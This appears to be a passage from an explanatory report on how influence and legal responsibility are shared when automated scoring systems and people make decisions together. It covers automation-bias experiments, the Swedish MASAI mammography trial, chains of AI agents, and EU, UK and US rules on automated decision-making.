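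The assessor must also know the probabilities or estimate them from records, and estimates based on few cases are unreliable. The caseworker released 10 of 100 flagged claims. Judging claims in the same way, she could plausibly have released 5 or 15 by chance, and her share would then have been about 6 or 15 per cent. An assessor comparing two offices on a month's data could therefore mistake luck for a difference in how they work. Where good estimates are impossible, Douer and Meyer recommend varying the inputs to see how much the result depends on them.

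Random faults cause a different error. If the payment system lost some of the caseworker's instructions and paid those claims anyway, the flags would predict the outcomes less well. The formula would then count the extra uncertainty as part of the human share, although no person caused it.

### Several people and several machines

The model describes one person and one automated module. An assessor who only wants the combined share of all the people in a pipeline can treat the machines as a single module, but the machine's variables should include only what the machines add themselves. For example, the payment system records "stop" or "pay" for every claim. This record predicts the outcome perfectly because it copies the caseworker's decision, so counting it as one of the machine's variables would reduce the caseworker's share to 0.

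Training makes this line even harder to draw. When the office retrains the scoring system on the caseworker's verdicts, next year's scores partly reflect her past judgement. The better the system imitates her, the more predictable her decisions become and the smaller her share, even though her past decisions now affect claims she will never see.

The manager has no share either. The threshold is the same for all 1,000 claims, so it cannot explain why the office stopped one claim and paid another. If the manager changed it from month to month, the effect would still reach the claims through the flags, and the formula would count it in the machine's share. The human share therefore measures the influence of people who handle cases, but not of people who write the rules, such as the manager and the system's developers.

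When several people are involved, their individual shares may not add up to their combined share. Suppose a supervisor reviews the 90 claims that the caseworker stopped and, judging independently, releases 9 of them. The office now stops 81 claims, and the two people's combined share is about 17 per cent. The assessor can calculate the supervisor's own share as the uncertainty that remains when both the flag and the caseworker's decision are known, which is about 10 per cent. The same calculation for the caseworker, with the supervisor's judgement known for every flagged claim, also gives about 10 per cent, so the two shares add up to more than 17 per cent.

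The assessor could make them add up by crediting one person first and giving the other whatever is left. Whoever is credited first gets 7 per cent and the other gets 10, so each person's share depends on the order. The assessor can't tell from the office's records which order is right, so the joint figure is safer to report.

### Responsibility for one past case

Douer and Meyer also discuss the counterfactual pivotality model, which measures each agent's responsibility for a single past event and handles any number of agents. An agent's action is pivotal if a different action would have changed the outcome. The agent's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, usually to other agents' actions, that would make the agent's action pivotal.

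Suppose a three-person appeals panel votes on whether to uphold a refusal. If the vote is 2 to 1, each member of the majority could have reversed the result by switching sides. No one else would have had to switch, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 3 to 0, one other member would have to switch before a member's own switch could change the result, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. The responsibilities total 2 in the first vote and 1.5 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

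Douer and Meyer think this measure has limited use for design. It requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, but a designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average across future cases that nobody can predict individually. People and machines also depend on each other's work, unlike voters, who cast separate ballots.

Despite these objections, an investigator can still use the measure after something has gone wrong. A wrongly refused claim would have been paid if either the flag or the caseworker's signature had been missing, so the scoring system and the caseworker each have a responsibility of 1. Her 11 per cent share of influence over all claims does not reduce this, because it describes the office's overall pattern of decisions.

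Neither measure closely matches how people assign blame. In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, participants read short descriptions of people and autonomous machines acting together in driving, medicine and the military. They mainly blamed whichever agent had broken a norm. In the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agents were people or machines. If the office published the 11 per cent figure, many readers would probably take it as the caseworker's share of the blame for each wrong refusal. But she could be entirely at fault in one case because she ignored clear evidence, and in another have done everything right but signed a refusal based on a bad record.

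## What has been measured when the stages are held by different people and systems?

The benefits office is an invented example, but researchers have studied real arrangements that resemble parts of it. Psychologists have given pairs of people an automated aid and counted the mistakes that went uncaught. Swedish doctors ran a trial with more than 100,000 women in which software scored mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) before any radiologist read them. More recent work compares ways of organising AI agents. These studies suggest that another person placed after the machine does not reliably catch its errors. Adding a person seems to help most when their main job is to examine the raw data.

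### Automating one stage for a pair

Wright's dissertation, *The Effects of Automation on Team Performance and Team Coordination* (2002), applied the four-stage model to teams. Wright and David Kaber later published an article on the same subject, *Effects of Automation of Information-Processing Functions on Teamwork* (2005).

In Wright's simulated defence task, two people protected a home base. One watched incoming aircraft on a radar screen and fired missiles at enemies. The other used information from reconnaissance aircraft to classify the incoming aircraft as enemy or friendly, so the two had to share what they knew. Wright compared four conditions that automated information acquisition, information analysis and decision selection to different degrees, each with fewer or more aircraft. She measured the teams' effectiveness, communication and workload, and outside observers rated their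 coordination.

The effects differed by stage. With automated acquisition, teammates communicated less and volunteered more information relative to how much they asked for. With automated analysis, the observers rated their coordination higher. Automated decision selection made teams more effective when the task was easy, but it also increased their workload. In the single-operator studies, more automation tended to reduce workload. The difference may be partly because a team member has to keep up with a partner as well as a machine.

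It is hard to tell whether the drop in communication is good. If a system displays what one partner used to ask the other for, the pair saves time. But asking can reveal a mistake. For example, a caseworker who phones the tax office about an odd income figure may learn that somebody mistyped it. If a records system fetches the figure automatically, she no longer has a reason to call.

Experiments like this can separate the stages because the researcher controls which one the machine performs. However, switching each of three stages on or off already gives eight combinations, so four conditions cannot cover them all. Wright's measures also describe how teams worked overall, not how they coped with a wrong output.

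### A second person at the same screen

Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment on wrong outputs from an automated aid. In it, 144 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told the students that the map and gauges were always right, but that the aid sometimes made mistakes. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

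Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot operated the controls while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count.

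If two people watched independently and each missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events (1.85 out of 6), both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time, so pairs would miss an average of about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have failed to detect a small benefit from a second person, but probably not one that large. The partners were evidently not independent. They looked at the same screen, used the same aid and could each leave the watching to the other. Skitka had considered this possibility beforehand, citing research on social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group.

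The aid caused most of the missed events. In another experiment in the report, students working alone with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students without one missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

Skitka also tried several remedies in the experiment with pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect. Telling students that they must verify the instructions did not significantly reduce errors. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. A warning can prompt people to question an instruction, but when the aid misses an event, it gives them no instruction to question.

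Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusions in the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000). A parallel simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center used professional pilots, and their crews also made errors of this kind. All of them flew in pairs, so the simulation cannot show whether a crew does better than a pilot alone. The only direct comparison used students, whose co-pilots were busy with arithmetic.

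### How an early mistake travels

In the flying task, the map and gauges stayed in view, so either partner could have corrected the aid. Later agents in a pipeline often work only from what earlier agents pass on.

Suppose a claim goes through four steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and no step corrects another. If the errors are independent, all four steps are right for about 81 per cent of claims (0.95⁴). With ten such steps, the figure is about 60 per cent. If the errors are not independent, the figure for four steps can range from 80 per cent, when no two steps fail on the same claim, to 95 per cent, when all four fail on the same claims.

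The calculation treats all errors alike, but some are much easier to correct than others. If the records system copies an income figure wrongly, a caseworker who sees the original payslip can correct it. But if the scoring system fails to flag a false claim, the claim never reaches her.

A filter limits how much everyone who works after it can catch. Suppose that 100 claims are false and the scoring system that filters them misses 30. Reviewers who see only flagged claims can catch at most 70, however many reviewers there are. One who recognises 90 per cent of those would catch 63, and a second, equally good reviewer who independently reads the same claims would raise the total to about 69. Reducing the filter's misses from 30 to 20 would help more, because the first reviewer alone would then catch 72.

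Highlighting does not impose this limit. Suppose the caseworker sees all the claims, with the suspicious ones marked. If she catches 90 per cent of the marked false claims and half of the unmarked ones, she stops 63 + 15 = 78. But if she only glances at the unmarked claims, the total falls back towards 63, and she has spent more time than if she had read only the marked ones. The students in Skitka's experiments had all the raw data and still missed many events that the aid did not announce. The benefit of highlighting therefore depends on how carefully people read the unmarked items.

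### The Swedish mammography trial

Radiologists face the same choice between filtering and highlighting when they use AI in breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so hospitals have a strong reason to reduce the number of readings.

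The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared AI-supported screening with the standard two readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one or the other. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial.

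In the AI-supported group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score throughout, but they read each scan before turning the marks on. The researchers told them to recall a woman for further tests if her scan was among the riskiest 1 per cent or so, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

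The program automated information analysis. The threshold also automated part of the orchestration by determining whether one or two readers examined a scan. A radiologist still decided whether to recall the patient, and could ask two colleagues for a joint decision on difficult scans.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
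| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, yet radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in it, with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. Doctors worry about treating these unnecessarily because they may never cause harm.

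### The cancers that screening missed

Finding more cancers at screening does not show whether a method misses fewer dangerous ones. To learn that, the researchers had to wait for the main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this outcome.

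The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI support would pass if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support narrowly passed. It also includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a statement on the final results, is headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases", and the counts were indeed lower, with 82 missed cancers with AI support and 93 without. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the reduction as non-significant, which is a better guide than the headline to what other screening programmes should expect.

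Screening found 80.5 per cent of known cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8 per cent in the comparison group. The difference was statistically significant, but it does not measure only cancers that would otherwise have been missed. Doctors knew of 420 cancers in the AI-supported group (338 found at screening and 82 between screenings) and 355 in the comparison group. Researchers formed the groups at random, so both probably had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the remaining 65 presumably had counterparts in the comparison group that had not yet caused symptoms. Finding such cancers early may save lives, but some may never have needed treatment, and only later screening rounds can show the balance.

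### What a filter would have hidden

An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), broke down the AI-supported group by risk score. The breakdown gives rare evidence of which cases people would not have seen if a machine had filtered them out.

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
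|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If the hospital had used the same program as a filter, so that radiologists saw only scans with a score of 10, they would have missed the 36 cancers in the other scans, or 15 per cent of the 244 they found. They would still have found 208, slightly more than the 203 found in a comparison group of almost exactly the same size, so anyone comparing the totals would have concluded that the filter did no harm. The 36 cancers appear in the results only because people read the scans that the filter would have removed.

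A less severe filter that removed only scans with scores of 1 to 7 would have saved radiologists over 30,000 readings and missed six cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one weighs six delayed diagnoses against the other work the radiologists could do with that time.

These counts probably understate the loss. Radiologists knew when a scan had a low score and may have read it less carefully, and some of the cancers they missed would appear as interval cancers. In earlier studies that applied the same version of the program to old scans, only 45 per cent of interval cancers had a score of 10, so most came from scans that would now get a single reader. However, about a quarter of the recalls among scans with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms women reported, such as a lump, so a woman whose scan the program had filtered out might still have got help if someone had asked her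 about symptoms.

The program's makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2 per cent of the scans in the full trial scored 10, so the threshold sent fewer scans to a second radiologist than the calibration implied. A hospital that adopts such a program has to check how it scores its own patients, because the same threshold can select a different share of them.

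### Why the radiologists could correct the program

Each raw scan went in full to at least one of the radiologists, whereas the caseworker in the benefits office sees only summaries of a tenth of the claims. Reading images was also the radiologists' main job, while Skitka's co-pilots had to watch the gauges on top of another task, and the pilots had a joystick to control.

In Lång and colleagues' analysis, the radiologists often disagreed with the program. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women whose scans were in the highest-risk group, even though their instructions favoured recall, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Automatically recalling the whole group would have called back another 301 women.

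The human share gives a rough idea of the radiologists' influence. Radiologists recalled 39 per cent of women in the highest-risk group, 10 per cent of the others with a score of 10, and 1.2 per cent of those with lower scores. From these rates, the entropy of the recall decision is about 0.150 bits, of which 0.126 bits remain once the risk group is known, so the human share is about 84 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the benefits office. Like the office's figure, this is an upper limit, and it includes the influence of symptoms that women reported.

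Some conditions of the trial may not hold in ordinary use. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to choose which group's scans to read, so they regularly practised without the program. The program failed to score scans for 342 women, and those scans went to standard reading by radiologists who were still used to it. Radiologists at a hospital that switched entirely to AI-supported screening would lose that practice. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on the program too much over time.

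That risk is hard to separate from a possible benefit. The increase in cancers found was 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the program and perhaps trusted it more as they saw which recalled women had cancer. Greater trust helps a radiologist spot a tumour that the program marks, but it could also make them less likely to search an image without marks.

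### Which part of the arrangement helped

The trial changed several things at once. Most scans had one reader instead of two, readers knew the risk score, and the program marked suspicious areas. A randomised trial can show that this package works for patients in a real hospital, including the effects of fatigue, habit and software failures, but not how much each part contributed.

Losing the second reader may matter less than it seems. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In the comparison group, the second radiologist could see the first's conclusion, as is normal in that region, so the two readings were not independent. The Skitka experiment with pairs is a more extreme case of the same problem. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading did in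 the comparison group.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an additional reader and did not show its results to the radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that any scan above a set score went to the radiologists' consensus meeting, even if neither of them had selected it. The program could therefore add cases to the meeting but not remove any. Hernström and colleagues report that studies of similar arrangements found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers than double reading, and suggest that the software or the way hospitals used it might explain the larger gain in their own trial. They had let radiologists see the scores, hoping this would make them more cautious about recalling low-risk women and less likely to overlook tumours in high-risk ones.

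The trial put automation bias to use, and this seems to have worked with this program, these readers and this population. All 16 radiologists came from one unit, and nearly all were experienced. The trial used one brand of scanner and one version of the program. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards, so screening elsewhere might start from a different balance of missed cancers and false alarms.

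### Chains of AI agents

AI agents can check each other's work as radiologists do, and they can fail to be independent as Skitka's pairs did. Liu also compared different ways of organising such agents. He explains the results mainly by "contextual transaction cost", his term for the effort and loss involved in making information usable when it passes from one agent to another. This includes the time and text a handoff uses, the detail that a summary drops, any drift in meaning, and the work of checking.

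Arrangements that imitated human organisations often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information, discussion among agents that shared the same errors, or a lot of checking. Arrangements in which agents worked from a shared record, or adapted to the task, did better when the information stayed available for inspection. In the benefits office, an agent that passes on a summary of a claim could lose details that would stay available if it added notes to a file every later agent can open.

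Shared errors reduce the benefit of using several agents. If three agents each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all run on the same model and always make the same errors, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, no more often than a single agent, though the office pays for three. For this reason, Liu expects that adding agents to a debate will help little unless they draw on different models, tools or evidence.

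The same applies to a checker at the end of a chain. Suppose a checker reviews the results of the four-step chain that gets 81 per cent of cases right, and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| Errors that the checker finds and corrects | Cases right at the end |
|---|---|
| No checker | 81% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 22% | 81% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 90% | 94% |

With this rate of false corrections, a checker has to find more than about a fifth of the errors before it helps. It may fall short of that if it runs on the same model as the agents it checks, because it will tend to accept their mistakes as plausible. To evaluate a real checker, an office would need to test it on cases with known answers and record both the errors it corrects and the correct results it makes wrong.

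Liu's results do not supply those two rates, because his main measure combines quality, the chance of success and cost:

Collective efficiency = quality × probability of success ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

Here λ sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose that quality is 0.8 throughout and λ is 1. A chain with a success rate of 0.81 and a cost of 0.2 scores 0.54. Adding a checker might raise the success rate to 0.87 but also raise the cost to 0.5, which would lower the score to 0.46 even though the chain makes fewer errors. That ranking is reasonable for an office that pays by the task, but not for a claimant whose payment depends on the result.

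Unlike laboratory teams and clinical trials, software experiments can run the same task through every arrangement. Liu could compare seven forms of organisation on identical tasks, while each woman in the Swedish trial had her scan read under only one arrangement. He could also vary how strongly the agents' errors were correlated, which nobody can set in advance for a group of radiologists. But his simulated agents have the error patterns he gave them, and they are not subject to boredom, deference to a senior colleague or loss of skill, which are among the main reasons a person at the end of a chain might miss what the agents missed. An office would therefore have to test its own reviewers, for instance by slipping cases with known errors into their work.

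## Who decides in law when one party's system scores and another party signs?

People often have extra legal rights, such as a right to an explanation or to a review by a person, when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. To know whether those rights apply, a court has to determine which step in the process was the decision. This is hard when one company's software scores an applicant and another company's employee signs the refusal, because each company can claim that the other one decided.

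In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Even then, the organisation has to give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

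### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading case from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden,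 which asked the CJEU whether computing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The score easily met the second condition because software produced it. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision by computing a score if a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

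In the four-stage model, computing a score is information analysis. The CJEU treated it as a decision because the next agent usually relies heavily on it. The court also applied the automation condition to the score, not to the loan, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not take the score outside Article 22. The employee's judgement matters only if it makes the bank rely less on the score.

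The CJEU had a practical reason for not treating the score as mere preparation. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the scoring and the final decision between them.

Credit scoring is still legal after the ruling, but scores of this kind now need one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether the German provision on credit scores meets the requirements for one of them. That court had serious doubts, because the provision regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

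### What later courts have done

The CJEU assumed that the banks relied heavily on the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* notes that the Wiesbaden court had worded its question to suggest such reliance. Within two weeks of the ruling, Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that it left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove this.

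German courts have since had to settle this case by case. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg inferred that the score was decisive because SCHUFA sells it and because of letters that banks had written. According to PayTechLaw, the court accepted that a score need not be the only reason for a refusal. A month later, the regional court in Bayreuth made proof easier still by presuming that a business that pays for scores relies on them, unless the agency shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth, 2025). It also ordered SCHUFA to explain which data had affected the score and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a defence.

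Other courts have been stricter with claimants. In *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), a Bavarian appeal court gave notice that it planned to reject a claim, reasoning that a score has no effect on a person if no third party sees it. In another Bavarian case (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), a lower court dismissed the claim and found that an agency has no duty to explain its scoring logic where there is no automated decision under Article 22.

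Courts have also ruled on how much an agency must explain when Article 22 does apply. The CJEU did so in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to lecture slides by Blasek (2025), an agency must explain the logic of a decision but need not hand over the algorithm. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA's general explanations were not enough. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the agency had to say which factors, with what weights, had produced one consumer's score of 85.96 per cent.

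Austria's supreme administrative court has also followed SCHUFA. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a company asked whether it owed an explanation merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The court cited its earlier position that profiling is itself a decision if it decisively guides what a third party does.

These rulings make an agency's duties depend on how others use its scores, which it doesn't control. The same score may be a decision when it goes to a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold, but only information when it goes to a bank that reads each applicant's accounts. An assessor who records only what the scoring system does couldn't tell these cases apart.

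### What the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, which brings duties for the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it. This classification doesn't depend on whether a machine made a particular decision. Annex III of the Act lists most high-risk uses, including evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it does at least one of the following:

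- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The idea is that such tasks rarely have a material influence on the outcome. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets all four conditions narrowly, and many of its examples come from benefits offices.

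| What the AI system does | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Flags applications that look fraudulent, for a case handler to investigate | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
| Answers factual questions about an applicant, such as age | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports, when the case handler must review the relevant information in them | Exempt |
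| Translates applications | Exempt |
| Suggests which official should assess an application | Not on the list of high-risk uses |

A person makes the final decision in all of the first four rows, but the status differs depending on whether the system evaluates the case. Fetching an applicant's age is information acquisition, while applying the law to her circumstances is information analysis. The draft's boundary therefore falls roughly between the first two stages, earlier than a reader might expect in a law about influence on decisions.

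The summary is a borderline case because, as in the earlier example of the corrected income figure, it can change the outcome by leaving something out. The draft avoids this problem by assuming that the case handler goes back to the reports. If she doesn't, the summary has much more influence than the exemption allows.

The order of the steps also matters. Software that checks a caseworker's completed decisions against past ones for quality control may qualify for the third exemption. Software that made the same comparison before she decided, and suggested an outcome, would not qualify. An office could thus change a system's legal status by moving it to a later step.

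A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their economic situation, reliability or likely behaviour. One of the Commission's examples is a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. That task could qualify for an exemption, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk.

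Under the draft, the Commission treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, even if some of them would be exempt on their own. This includes AI agents that work through linked actions. A vendor could not escape the rules by selling a scoring system as four separate modules, each with a narrow task. A separable function, such as a translation tool that doesn't feed into the assessment, could still be exempt.

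Providers assess their own systems, and the classification depends on the use they intend, so they have a large say in the rating, as vendors do with the SAE levels for cars. But a provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can penalise it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission also warns that a clause excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them.

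### Later dates and unfinished guidance

The rules for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and by October had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

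Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already in use before the new dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits office that installed its scoring system in 2025 and never significantly changed its design could have until then to comply.

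The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and closed the consultation in July. It had not adopted a final version as of 20 November, according to Legal 500. Even the final guidelines will not bind courts, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Tests in the UK and the United States

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the relevant parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law enforcement provisions, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same wording.

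Parliament left others to work out what "meaningful" means. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the draft interprets "decision" broadly to include a conclusion or outcome that a system reaches. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that a reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

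California's test is whether technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The state's privacy agency approved the rules in July 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for important decisions have until January 2027 to comply. Under the definition quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025), a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

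Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the agency (the CPPA) narrowed the rules' definition of automated decision-making technology after the governor urged caution. A company still cannot escape the definition by calling its algorithm something else. The CPPA explained in its responses to public comments that the definition covers any technology that replaces human decision-making, whether or not it uses AI.

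The White House Office of Management and Budget set a third test, for US federal agencies, in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. An AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Human oversight alone does not take a system out of this category. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put safeguards in place, including testing before use.

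### The benefits office under each test

The benefits office pays 900 of its 1,000 claims without review, and its caseworker stops 90 of the 100 that the scoring system flags. The table treats the office as if each rule applied to it, although California's rule covers businesses and the memorandum covers federal agencies.

| Test | The 90 refusals | The 900 payments without review |
|---|---|---|
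| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Arguably automated, since the caseworker follows nine flags in ten | Automated |
| EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines | High-risk system | Same high-risk system |
| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Depends on how she reviews the claims | Automated |
| California: no human involvement | Probably automated while she sees only a summary | Automated |
| US federal: principal basis | Probably high-impact | High-impact |

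The tests largely agree on the payments, where no person was involved. But few claimants will use their rights to contest a payment unless it is too small, and those rights don't help an auditor looking for overpayments. The tests disagree about the refusals, which claimants are much more likely to contest.

The SCHUFA test depends mainly on how often the caseworker follows a flag. Nine times in ten may or may not count as "almost all cases". If the vendor improved the system so that its flags were nearly always right, and she correctly stopped 99 of every 100 flagged claims, the score would look more like a decision, even though she was reading just as carefully as before.

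It may also matter who runs the software. The CJEU was worried about people who were refused by one company when a different company knew how the score worked. If the vendor runs the scoring system as a service and keeps its weights secret, claimants are in much the same position as OQ. If the office runs the system itself and can explain it, that problem does not arise, and a court might look only at whether the refusal as a whole was automated. The caseworker's review would then count for much more.

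Under the AI Act, the scoring system is high-risk whether the caseworker accepts every flag or none, because it evaluates claims for a public benefit and probably profiles claimants. The draft accepts human involvement as evidence that a system's task is narrow or preparatory, but a recommendation does not become a preparatory task because a person reviews it.

The UK and California tests depend most on the caseworker's own work. She can release a flagged claim and ask for missing documents, which counts in the office's favour under both tests. But California's definition also requires her to analyse other relevant information, and she normally has only the scoring system's summary. If the office gave her the full records, she might meet this requirement with no change to the software or her authority.

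### Is a signature enough?

Critics of the human-involvement tests can object that a signature is easy to add. National Law Review notes that an organisation with enough human involvement can use such technology without triggering California's rules, and so avoid burdensome compliance work. If the benefits office added an "approve" button for the 900 unreviewed payments and an employee spent five seconds on each, the batch would take 75 minutes. Reading each claim properly, at ten minutes a claim, would take 150 hours, so the office would have a strong incentive to choose the button.

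A dispute in Austria shows how hard it can be to judge whether a person really makes the final decision. The public employment service, AMS, had developed an algorithm to assess jobseekers' chances on the labour market. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the data protection authority accepted that AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to its advisers. But it argued that the guidelines did not bind AMS and that nobody could check whether advisers followed them, so some decisions might rest entirely on the profiling. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a court annulled the authority's 2020 decision after more than five years. By then AMS had deleted the data and abandoned the project.

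But regulators don't have to accept a signature at face value. They can examine how people actually review cases, and some already do. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and found that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*). The ICO's draft assessment of its new guidance, *ADM impact assessment* (2026), also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

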